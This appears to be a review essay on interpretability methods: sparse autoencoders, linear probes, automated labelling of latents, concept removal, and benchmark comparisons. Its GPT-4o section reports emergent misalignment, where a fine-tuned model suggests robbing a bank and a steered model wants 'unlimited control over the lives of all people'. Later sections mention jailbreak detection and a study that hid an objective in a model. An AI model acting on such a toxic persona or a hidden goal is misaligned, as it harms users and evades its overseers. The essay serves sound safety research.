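A third group of methods allows no negative numbers in either *Z* or *D*. These methods can only add atoms together, not subtract them, so the atoms tend to represent parts of things, such as ears or fur. *CRAFT* (2022) introduced a well-known method of this kind. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it, CRAFT learns its dictionary from random crops of photographs. To explain a new photograph, it keeps the dictionary fixed and looks for the non-negative codes that best reconstruct the activation.

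Rocchi and colleagues list a method called ICE under the right-angle rule, but Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), who invented it, preferred non-negative factors. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* compared these with clustering and PCA in a test with 157 people. Each participant saw photographs with one region highlighted and chose which of five extracted concepts it showed. For one standard network, people were right 74% of the time with non-negative factors, 66% with clusters and 38% with PCA. Guessing would have given 20%. The advantage over clustering could have been chance in two of the three settings tested, but the advantage over PCA was clear in all three.

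PCA still preserved the network's answers best when Zhang and colleagues replaced its activations with each method's reconstructions. The method that preserved the most information therefore produced the concepts that people found hardest to recognise. Participants didn't notice the difficulty, as they were about 78% confident in their answers with both PCA's concepts and the non-negative ones from the same network.

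The remaining rule limits how many atoms each input may use. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers now often use to extract concepts from language models, are based on this rule.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE relies on the idea that a large collection of texts covers a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few. Its dictionary can therefore have many more atoms than the activation has dimensions, provided that only a few atoms are active at once. If networks store concepts in superposition, the dictionary needs these extra atoms to give each concept its own.

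The SAE has two parts, an encoder that computes the codes and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from them. In the version that Peng and colleagues describe as common, the encoder turns an activation *a* into codes

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*(*a* − *b*) + *c*)).

*W* has one row for each latent, and *b* and *c* are lists of numbers that the SAE learns along with *W*. The expression inside TopK gives each latent a score. TopK keeps the *K* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative numbers that remain with zero. The decoder then adds up the atoms *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on in the proportions given by the codes, plus a fixed list of numbers *e*:

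*â* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the reconstruction loss ‖*a* − *â*‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, over a large set of activations.

For example, suppose a small SAE takes activations of two numbers and has a dictionary of three atoms, *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let *b*, *c* and *e* be zero, let the rows of *W* be the atoms, and let *K* be 1. The activation (3, 4) gives the scores 3, 4 and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original activation.

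The activation (3, 1) doesn't fit as well. Its scores are 3, 1 and 2.6, so TopK keeps the first, the decoder returns (3, 0), and the loss is 1. If many activations looked like this one, training would move the atoms to fit them better.

The older way to keep codes sparse is to leave out TopK and add a penalty to the loss:

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …).

This is called an L1 penalty, and a larger λ pushes more of the codes to zero. The three atoms can rebuild (3, 4) exactly in many ways, for example as 5*d*₃ or as 3*d*₁ + 4*d*₂. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the first and 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the second, so it favours the first, as TopK does. The penalty also makes the nonzero codes slightly too small. The best value for *z*₃ is 4.95 instead of 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error.

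Suppose *d*₁ stands for snow and *d*₂ for pointed ears. The two occur together in so many of the wolf photographs that the dictionary might also contain *d*₃ for the combination. The SAE would then describe a wolf in the snow as 5 units of *d*₃ and none of *d*₁. This description is sparse, but it hides snow, the concept the engineer needs to find.

The researcher chooses *K* and the number of latents. OpenAI researchers trained an SAE on the language model GPT-4o, using about 136 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It has 2.1 million latents and a *K* of 64, so at most about 0.003% of the latents are active on any one token. With so many latents, a dictionary can have room for narrow concepts. Peng and colleagues count this as a strength of SAEs and give the example of a latent for "rabbit", which would have been far less informative if it had responded to all animals. However, the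 same SAE can extract very different concepts from the same data if training starts from a different random seed, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*.

### From a latent to a name

The obvious way to name a latent is to read the texts that activate it most. Peng and colleagues describe one latent that is most active on passages about Constantinople and the Eastern Roman Empire in English, French and Spanish, so "Byzantine Empire" is a natural name. Another of their examples responds to people named Katie or Kathryn.

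No one can interpret millions of latents by hand, so researchers use automated interpretation. They give a language model some texts on which a latent is highly active and some on which it is not, and ask it to describe what the first group has in common. They then have a language model judge which texts in a set fit that description, without giving it the latent's activations. The more closely its judgments match the activations, the higher the description scores.

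Suppose a latent is active on 50 of 100 news headlines. Given the description "protests", the language model classifies 45 of these 50 and 10 of the others as matching, so it agrees with the latent on 45 + 40 = 85 headlines. Given "politics", it classifies all 50 as matching but also 30 of the others, so it agrees on only 50 + 20 = 70. "Politics" scores lower because it is too broad. However, if the other 50 headlines had all been about cooking, "politics" would have scored 100, so a high score is weak evidence for a description unless the comparison texts include near misses.

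### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is the best-known example of a puzzling result that extraction explained. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o became malicious in unrelated conversations after they trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reported the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

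People would describe the training examples as "insecure code" or "bad car advice" and the result as something like "generally evil". It wasn't obvious what connected the examples to the result, or which concept to test for, so Wang and colleagues compared the model's latents before and after fine-tuning, an approach they call model diffing.

They used the SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it processed ordinary pre-training text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out malicious answers, and calculated how much each latent's average activation had risen after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and numbered them by rank.

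A latent's activation may rise without affecting behaviour, so they then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents by adding a multiple of its atom to the activations. For the 40 latents that made the model most malicious, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. The final list was the ten latents with the strongest effect.

Latent #10 had the strongest effect. In pre-training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chats, it activated on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to ignore its rules. The steered model answered like a comically evil character, and when someone offered to grant it a wish, its answer was "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Wang and colleagues named the latent "toxic persona". Several others on the list were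 related to sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire and scathing reviews. An investigator listing concepts to explain a malicious chatbot would probably have included toxicity but might well have left out scathing reviews.

Steering towards the toxic persona latent made the original model malicious, and steering away from it suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. The rise in the latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models examined from all the aligned ones. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model gave no malicious answers to the test questions at that level. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the data was bad for health advice and 75% for code.

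The researchers also have a plausible explanation for why fine-tuning activates the latent. When they steered the original model towards the toxic persona, it became better at predicting the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse on almost all the good-advice ones. Adopting the persona is therefore an easy way for a model to fit the bad advice, and the model takes on the rest of the persona's behaviour as well. Reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which is some evidence for this explanation that does not depend on the SAE.

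This is strong evidence that an SAE can supply a good hypothesis. It is weaker evidence that an SAE can reveal a problem nobody knows about, because Wang and colleagues already knew how the model misbehaved and had questions that triggered the misbehaviour. They acknowledge this and repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents 45th, 47th and 73rd, so anyone reading the top 100 descriptions would have found all four. Two of the original ten latents fell out of the top 1,000. The researchers don't know how to do the steering step without a measure of the bad behaviour, because they couldn't tell which latents caused it.

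Their comparison was also easier than most because the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Months of training on many tasks would have produced more changes, making the important one harder to find.

### Too many latents

Critics object that nobody can read the output of such a method. Reading 2.1 million latents at a minute each would take 35,000 hours, or more than 17 years of full-time work. Automated interpretation would replace the latents with 2.1 million short descriptions, which would not be much easier to get through. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, people already had trouble with 32 concepts.

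Supporters reply that a computer can rank the list first, so nobody has to read all of it. ACE ranks concepts by their TCAV scores. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by change and then by effect, which narrowed 2.1 million latents to ten.

The two rankings can differ a lot. Only four of the ten latents with the strongest effects were among the 100 that had risen most, and one ranked as low as 573rd. A researcher who stopped at the top 100 would have missed the other six. Ranking every latent by its effect would avoid this, but would require steering the model 2.1 million times and grading the answers each time.

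Wang and colleagues also looked only for latents that had increased. A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), takes the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases for each subject. The decreases could matter as much, since a model may become harmful by losing something, such as a tendency to refuse. Raising those latents again might repair the model.

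Ranking concepts requires a criterion. Wang and colleagues had two versions of a model and a known fault, and ACE is given a class to explain. An auditor who has only one finished model and wants to know whether anything is wrong with it has a much harder job.

### Wrong names

The other common objection is that the names may be wrong or too broad. One of the ten latents that made GPT-4o malicious has the description "misc. fiction/narration: mixed-genre textual corpus", which is almost uninformative. Even the name "toxic persona" took some interpretation. The passages that most activated that latent included a news report about an award for sexist remarks, which is about toxic speech but isn't in the voice of a toxic character. Wang and colleagues note that the highest activations often don't fall on the words that seem most relevant.

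The best reply is to test the name on new inputs, as the researchers did. If latent #10 represents a persona, it should respond more strongly to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a rule-breaking character than to other jailbreaks. The researchers collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones, and had a language model identify the jailbreaks that described such a character. The latent's peak activation distinguished these from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second result is more informative, because a latent for toxic or forbidden content in general would probably have done well only on the first comparison.

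Peng and colleagues go further and suggest that a researcher no longer needs a latent once it has given her an idea. If the latent's description is "snow", she can label photographs for snow and test the concept directly. If the description is wrong, the test will probably fail, and she will lose some time but won't draw a false conclusion.

This works only for wrong names that are interesting enough to test. An engineer who labels the snow direction "wolf" will not be surprised to find it in a wolf detector, and will move on to the next latent without testing the name. Automated interpretation scores may not reveal the mistake either, since Rocchi and colleagues point out that even random dictionaries can achieve similar scores.

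The choice of latents can also bring back the confirmation bias that extraction was supposed to avoid. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* ranks the latents, then selects from them by hand based on their descriptions. Following earlier work, it prioritises latents for jailbreaks, harmful content, deception and sarcasm, and suppressed latents for refusal and empathy. This is a reasonable way to shorten a list of 400 latents per subject, but it favours causes that people already suspect. It would probably have excluded the latent for miscellaneous fiction, even though steering with that latent made GPT-4o malicious.

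## Which approach does better on known and on unknown concepts

A doctor who wants to detect aneurysms in a network's activations can train a probe on labelled scans or, if someone has already trained an SAE on the same network, look for a latent that responds to aneurysms. Researchers can measure which of the two detects aneurysms better. An engineer who never thought that her wolf detector might rely on snow can't train a probe for it. She can read descriptions of latents, or she can ask a language model what the detector might have learned by mistake, so unsupervised discovery has alternatives for unknown concepts too.

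Several groups have compared the two approaches since early 2025. Methods that use labels have mostly done better when the concept is known. There is less evidence on unknown concepts. SAEs did well in some of these tests, but in others a much simpler method found the same concepts.

### 113 yes-or-no questions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for a practical task on which SAEs beat simpler methods. They chose probing and collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the last token's activation at one layer.

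Some of their probes were logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and four other standard classifiers, all trained on these raw activations. The others used the latents of SAEs that Google had published for the same model. For each question, the researchers compared every latent's average activation on the "yes" texts with its average on the "no" texts, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences, and trained a logistic regression on those. For example, a latent that averages 4 on basketball players and 1 on other athletes would rank above one that averages 6 and 5.

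The latents seemed likely to help because a raw activation contains thousands of numbers, and a probe trained on few examples can easily fit an accidental pattern among them. If one latent already represents basketball, the probe has little left to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels.

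They also tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary probes would improve results. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data (examples set aside for choosing between methods) and measured it on separate test data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data, while the SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. Adding the SAE probe would lower the test score from 0.90 to 0.88, because it would be picked for its higher validation score.

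With plenty of clean data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Results were similar with scarce data and with unequal classes. When labels were flipped, the validation data were unreliable too, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, and logistic regression did better on average. The researchers acknowledge that including several SAE probes could put SAEs at a disadvantage, because one is more likely to be picked for a validation score that was high by chance. But the best SAE probe also did worse than the best ordinary probe in a direct comparison.

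A latent can look perfect on one set of texts and still fail on another. One latent detected whether English texts contained the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this dropped to 0.64 when the texts were translated into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, although its automatic description mentioned only living rooms and parlours.

Bricken and colleagues earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They gave the SAE probe each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, rather than only its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better than ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probes use the whole text, with a better way of combining the tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports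 that the researchers wanted SAEs to do better, but each promising result disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on two layers in each of two Gemma models. The 500 concepts for each layer came from automatically generated descriptions of the SAEs' latents. This should have favoured the SAEs, because every concept supposedly had a matching latent.

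A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without it. The test examples included near misses, which used a related word in a different sense. To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing its activations towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a single low rating lowers sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and if any rating is 0, the overall score is 0.

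These are the averages over both models and all four layers for the main methods:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
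| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

The difference in means is the method that Scherbakov and colleagues used for their 1,036 concepts. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. For detection, prompting means asking the language model that judged the steered answers whether a text contains the concept. For steering, it means telling the Gemma model to include the concept.

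When Wu and colleagues used the automatic descriptions to choose SAE latents, the latents were far behind the linear probe at detecting concepts. When they used the training examples instead, and changed nothing else, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap. Much of the SAEs' poor performance therefore came from descriptions that pointed to the wrong latents, as Wu and colleagues suspected. But counting words did almost as well as the better-chosen latents, so many of these concepts must have been easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

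Supervised methods did less well at steering than at detection. The linear probe, nearly the best detector, steered worse than the SAE. A probe only needs a direction that separates the examples, and moving activations along that direction may not produce text about the concept. Using labels to choose SAE latents didn't improve steering either. The difference in means beat the SAE, but no method that changed activations came close to prompting on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and SAEs about 0.17.

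The success of prompting is mainly a reason for caution about using concept directions to control chatbots. Companies train these models to follow instructions, so they can easily comply with a request like "mention the Golden Gate Bridge", but their compliance doesn't show how they represent the bridge.

### DeepMind's retreat

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 on a task closer to what a regulator might need. The task was to detect whether a user's request to a chatbot was harmful, even if it came with a jailbreak. They trained their probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

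A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit the training data and worked on similar requests, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but training them further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

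DeepMind's researchers had good reason to hope for a better result, since they had trained and published the Gemma SAEs that all three studies used. After these results and the work by other groups, they made SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to help with debugging puzzling behaviour, but no longer thought that a bit more work would make models easy to understand. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

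The three studies are not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one with 113 tasks, and most of the evidence comes from one family of models and one collection of SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another group and again found no advantage. They also tried eight SAE designs on a smaller Gemma model. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend could have been due to chance.

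### What the labels add

An SAE's latents can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. The small SAE from earlier had the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and kept only its highest-scoring latent. It encodes the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1) identically, as 3 units of the first atom, because the first latent has the highest score both times. If the sign of the activation's second number shows whether an athlete plays basketball, a probe on the activations can tell the two apart, but a probe on the latents can't, however many examples it is trained on.

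Smith and colleagues found signs of this loss when they trained linear probes on activations that the SAE had rebuilt from its latents. These probes were significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, probes did better when the SAE allowed more latents to be active at once and when each probe used more latents. Both changes preserve more information but make the probe harder to interpret.

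Losing information in an SAE might help a probe trained on only ten examples if everything lost were irrelevant. But the SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, without regard to what is relevant to the probe, and a rare or faint concept contributes little to reconstruction. In a synthetic test where the true concepts were known, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data.

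Labels solve this problem by specifying which concept the probe is trained to detect. Harmful intent may be many concepts inside the model rather than one. Smith and colleagues suggest that their probe may have captured a mixture of them, which an SAE would split among many latents. If so, the SAE may have separated the concepts correctly and still be a poor tool for a regulator who wants one detector.

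Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these tests don't measure the quality of an SAE. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better probes, because it is only a guess that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a similar point. One reply to Marks in the same discussion was that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. His objection supports using SAEs to describe a model, but it doesn't give the doctor a reason to choose a latent over a probe.

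### Concepts as answers

Peng and colleagues largely accept these results, but argue that the concept is an input in all the tests. The researcher already has a concept in mind, such as "basketball player" or "harmful request", and uses a method to detect it or steer towards it. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful when the concept is the output, as when someone asks what the headlines that attract many clicks have in common.

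They explain the difference by saying that discovery can work despite errors that would ruin a detector. A latent that is active on only 60 of every 100 headlines expressing surprise is a poor detector, but its description can still give a researcher the idea of testing surprise.

The argument is plausible, but SAEs' worse performance on known concepts doesn't show that they are better than other methods at discovering unknown ones. Showing that would require comparing SAEs with other discovery methods.

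### Headlines and speeches

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) provides the best comparison of this kind. The same five researchers wrote the position paper, so the main evidence for their view comes from their own method. The method starts with a collection of texts and an outcome to explain, such as the number of clicks on each headline. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and an SAE learns a dictionary from the embeddings. The method then selects the latents that best predict the outcome and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

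The method was also applied to speeches in the US Congress, with the speaker's party as the outcome. The latents in that dictionary included the Postal Service, tax cuts for the wealthy, and criticism of Congress for doing nothing. A political scientist could have thought of any one of these, but might not have listed all of them for testing.

Here the competing methods did have to discover concepts. One selected numbers directly from the embeddings, without an SAE. Others asked a language model for hypotheses, grouped the texts by topic, or looked for telling words and phrases. On synthetic data where the researchers knew the right hypotheses, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that the SAE method led by at least 0.06 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings.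 It also used 10 to 100 times less computing than recent methods based on language models. According to Peng and colleagues, people also rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

This is a real advantage over reasonable baselines, though the gain on the synthetic data is modest. The language models that suggested the competing hypotheses date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones would probably suggest better hypotheses, but they would also write better descriptions of the SAE's latents, so it isn't obvious which approach would gain more.

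A more basic limitation is that the method explains why people click on headlines, not what a network does. An auditor could adapt it by replacing the clicks with a network's outputs. For example, they could collect job applications, score them with a hiring model, and look for concepts that predict a high score. Peng and colleagues recommend this sort of audit. But the SAE's concepts would describe the applications rather than the hiring model's internals, and the auditor could run the same audit without access to the model's activations.

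Economists have begun to use SAEs in a similar way. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes using an SAE already trained on other texts to generate a very large number of concepts, then formally testing them on the data of interest. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses SAEs to study texts that language models produce. It argues that asking a language model to find the patterns is hard to scale and makes large, systematic analyses difficult. An SAE, by contrast, supplies a large, fixed list of candidates that a researcher can rank again for each new question.

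That advantage matters most to someone with a million documents. An engineer with only a few hundred misclassified wolf images could instead show them all to a language model and ask what they have in common.

### The hidden objective

Marks and colleagues set a harder test of discovery in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), where teams examined a language model to find an objective that the researchers had hidden in it. This is much closer to an auditor's real problem than the headlines are, because the teams had to find out something about the model itself.

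SAE-based methods at first seemed best for this job, but Marks later wrote that semantic search had proved a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages by their meaning rather than their exact words, so an investigator can search the model's training data for anything related to a suspicion without looking inside the model. Marks concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. He saw this more as evidence against the need for interpretability in general than against SAEs in particular.

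Despite this result, SAEs can still be useful in some audits. Semantic search requires the training data, which an outside auditor of a hiring model is unlikely to get. It also requires a query, so it works best for someone who already has a rough idea of what to look for. An SAE needs neither, but it does need the model's activations, which many outside auditors can't get either.

The same question about baselines applies to the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Someone who had read enough of the reasoning models' remarks about a "bad boy persona" might have reached much the same idea without an SAE.

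### Results on the wrong side of the line

Kantamneni and colleagues found a counterexample to a strict version of Peng and colleagues' division, under which supervised methods would be little help with unknown concepts. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one SAE latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, yet it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers looked at the data and saw that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Nobody had been looking for this difference, so finding it appeared to be a success for SAEs.

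They then ran an ordinary probe for "human or ChatGPT" over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it was again most active on punctuation. A probe for a known label can therefore reveal an unknown concept if someone checks which inputs activate it most. The engineer could do this with a probe for "wolf". If photographs of empty snowy fields scored high, she would discover without an SAE that the probe was responding to snow.

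Such a probe has only one direction, however, so its scores would mix ears, muzzles and snow together. An SAE might list them separately. Kantamneni and colleagues count this as a theoretical advantage of SAEs. They also note a practical one, which is that websites already describe many published latents. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless requests, and cleaned up the data before training the probes. They admit that the cleanup helped the ordinary probes that later beat the SAEs.

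In another dataset, a latent for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect that many sentences were mislabelled. The result of a vote among three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression could also pick out suspicious sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled ones, probably because the SAE was not trained on those labels. A latent might similarly help a doctor notice that colleagues have consistently mislabelled one type of aneurysm.

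SAEs have also done well on some known concepts. Both Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs were better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for search patterns in code. Smith and colleagues consider such cases rather niche. Peng and colleagues themselves cite newer positive results by Arad and colleagues on steering and by Cywiński and Deja on making image generators forget concepts. They also cite work by Nguyen and colleagues that favours SAEs when cost matters.

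In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenge the AxBench result. They replaced the automatic descriptions of latents with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They checked whether each latent was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag and on few tokens in other posts. They also estimated how strongly each latent affects the output, using a measure from Arad and colleagues. For each website, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and steered Gemma-2-9B with them.

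On several of the websites, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model and SAEs scored less than 0.2. Prompting still worked better. The researchers call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products.

The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards whichever concept a user chooses. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs that matched best, so a particular concept a user wants, such as baseball, may well not be among them. The selected latents also steered better than random ones even with the old automatic descriptions, so part of the gain came from choosing latents that are good for steering rather than from better names. Their concepts and layers also differed from those in AxBench, so the comparison with LoRA is only approximate.

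Their method and the better of the two SAE detectors in AxBench both need labelled data to find the right latent, which makes them partly supervised. When SAEs do well on known concepts, it is often because researchers used labels to choose the latent.

Marks describes a problem that the division between known and unknown concepts leaves out: sometimes a person knows the concept but can't get data that isolate it. His everyday example is a classifier that reads short biographies and relies on gender. Someone who notices this can switch off the latents related to gender without collecting gender labels. Here too, a simple baseline, deleting the gendered words, worked well. A harder case is a model that might be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes. When the user is right, the two answers are the same, so examples can't easily show which one the model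 is giving. Marks thinks interpretability will be most valuable for problems like this. Another participant in the discussion doubted that they would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

### An experiment on both kinds of task

No published comparison tests the same methods on the same networks both before and after the methods are given the concept. Such an experiment could settle most of the dispute.

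The experimenters would train, say, 60 networks, planting one unwanted concept in each of 50 and none in the other 10. They should plant the concepts during ordinary training, because a short extra round on one narrow subject may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. Some concepts should be easy for a language model to guess immediately, such as snow behind wolves. Others should be familiar but hard to guess, such as a full stop at the end of a text, and a few should have no short name in any language.

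In the first round, teams would know only what each network is for. One team would use an SAE with automated interpretation. Another would train a probe on the network's own answers and study the inputs that activate it. A third would show inputs and answers to a language model and ask it to propose concepts, and a fourth would test a long list of concepts written by people in advance. All four would use the same language model and submit ten guesses per network. Each team's score would be the number of planted concepts it found, minus a penalty for false alarms in the ten clean networks. The experimenters would report the compute used to train the SAE as a separate figure, since one SAE can be used in many audits.

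In the second round, the experimenters would reveal the concepts and give the teams labelled examples. The teams would then compete with each other and with a prompting baseline at detection and steering.

If Peng and colleagues are right, the team with the SAE should lead in the first round and fall behind in the second. If the language model that sees only inputs and outputs finds just as many concepts, the only reasons to use SAEs for discovery would be cost and convenience. The SAE team might also lead only on concepts that are hard to guess or have no name. Its advantage would then depend on whether any person or model could have listed the concept, rather than on whether this investigator knew it.

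## Whether the concepts found are the ones the model uses

Most tests that compare probes with SAEs measure how well each method detects a concept. That is enough for a regulator who only wants a detector, but not for a doctor who wants to know why a network graded a scan as severe. A concept may be readable in a network without affecting its answers, as "evening" was in the husky network. An SAE latent with a sensible description is no better proof of an effect than an accurate probe.

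Extraction methods face a further difficulty because they must first divide the activations into concepts, and many divisions may fit the activations equally well. Someone testing for a chosen concept, such as "evening", does not have this problem.

### Readable but unused

In the late 2010s, researchers trained probes for parts of speech and other grammatical properties on many language networks, and often took high accuracy as a sign that the network had learned grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) objected that the probe itself might have learned the grammar. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network couldn't have learned random labels invented after its training, so a probe that predicted them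 well must have memorised them.

Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. A probe that is 97% accurate on parts of speech and 92% accurate on random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points. Linear probes were much more selective than small neural networks used as probes, which is a good argument for keeping probes simple.

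A selective probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that it affects the output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the activations. In synthetic tests, they could predict a property well above chance even when it was pure noise. Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks had started with, and training had not removed it.

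### Removing a concept

The obvious remedy is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the output changes. If φ is a concept direction of length 1, one can remove it by subtracting the activation's projection:

*h*′ = *h* − (φ·*h*)φ.

For φ = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), the projection of *h* onto φ is 2, so *h*′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) repeated this step with a new probe each time, until no linear probe could find the concept. The paper found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much a language model's predictions worsened when that property was removed.

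Removing one concept can damage another. Suppose the directions for snow and pointed ears both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. If an activation consists of one unit of ears, removing the snow direction lowers its projection onto the ears direction from 1 to 0.75. If the wolf score then falls, the engineer may attribute the drop to snow when the change in ears caused it. Elazar and colleagues guarded against this by also removing the same number of random directions for comparison. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, a method that prevents every linear probe from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. But if snow and pointed ears usually occur together in the photographs, even the smallest change that removes snow will also affect ears.

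A removal test can also miss a concept that the network uses. The same information may remain in another layer or in a form that linear probes can't detect, so the output stays the same.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described another error, in which an intervention changes the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Imagine a layer with two neurons. The first is 1 for snowy photographs and 0 for others, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every photograph, but activating it would raise the wolf score. The direction (0.71, 0.71) detects snow perfectly, because snowy photographs have a projection of 0.71 and others a projection of 0. If the engineer changes the projection of a photograph without snow to 0.71, its activation changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the active second neuron raises the wolf score. The direction therefore detects snow and changes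 the output under intervention, although snow never affects this network's answers in normal operation. TCAV, which measures the effect of a tiny step along a direction, would also wrongly indicate that the network uses this one.

Interventions are still better evidence than probe accuracy that a model uses a concept, especially when several give consistent results, as steering towards and away from the toxic persona latent did.

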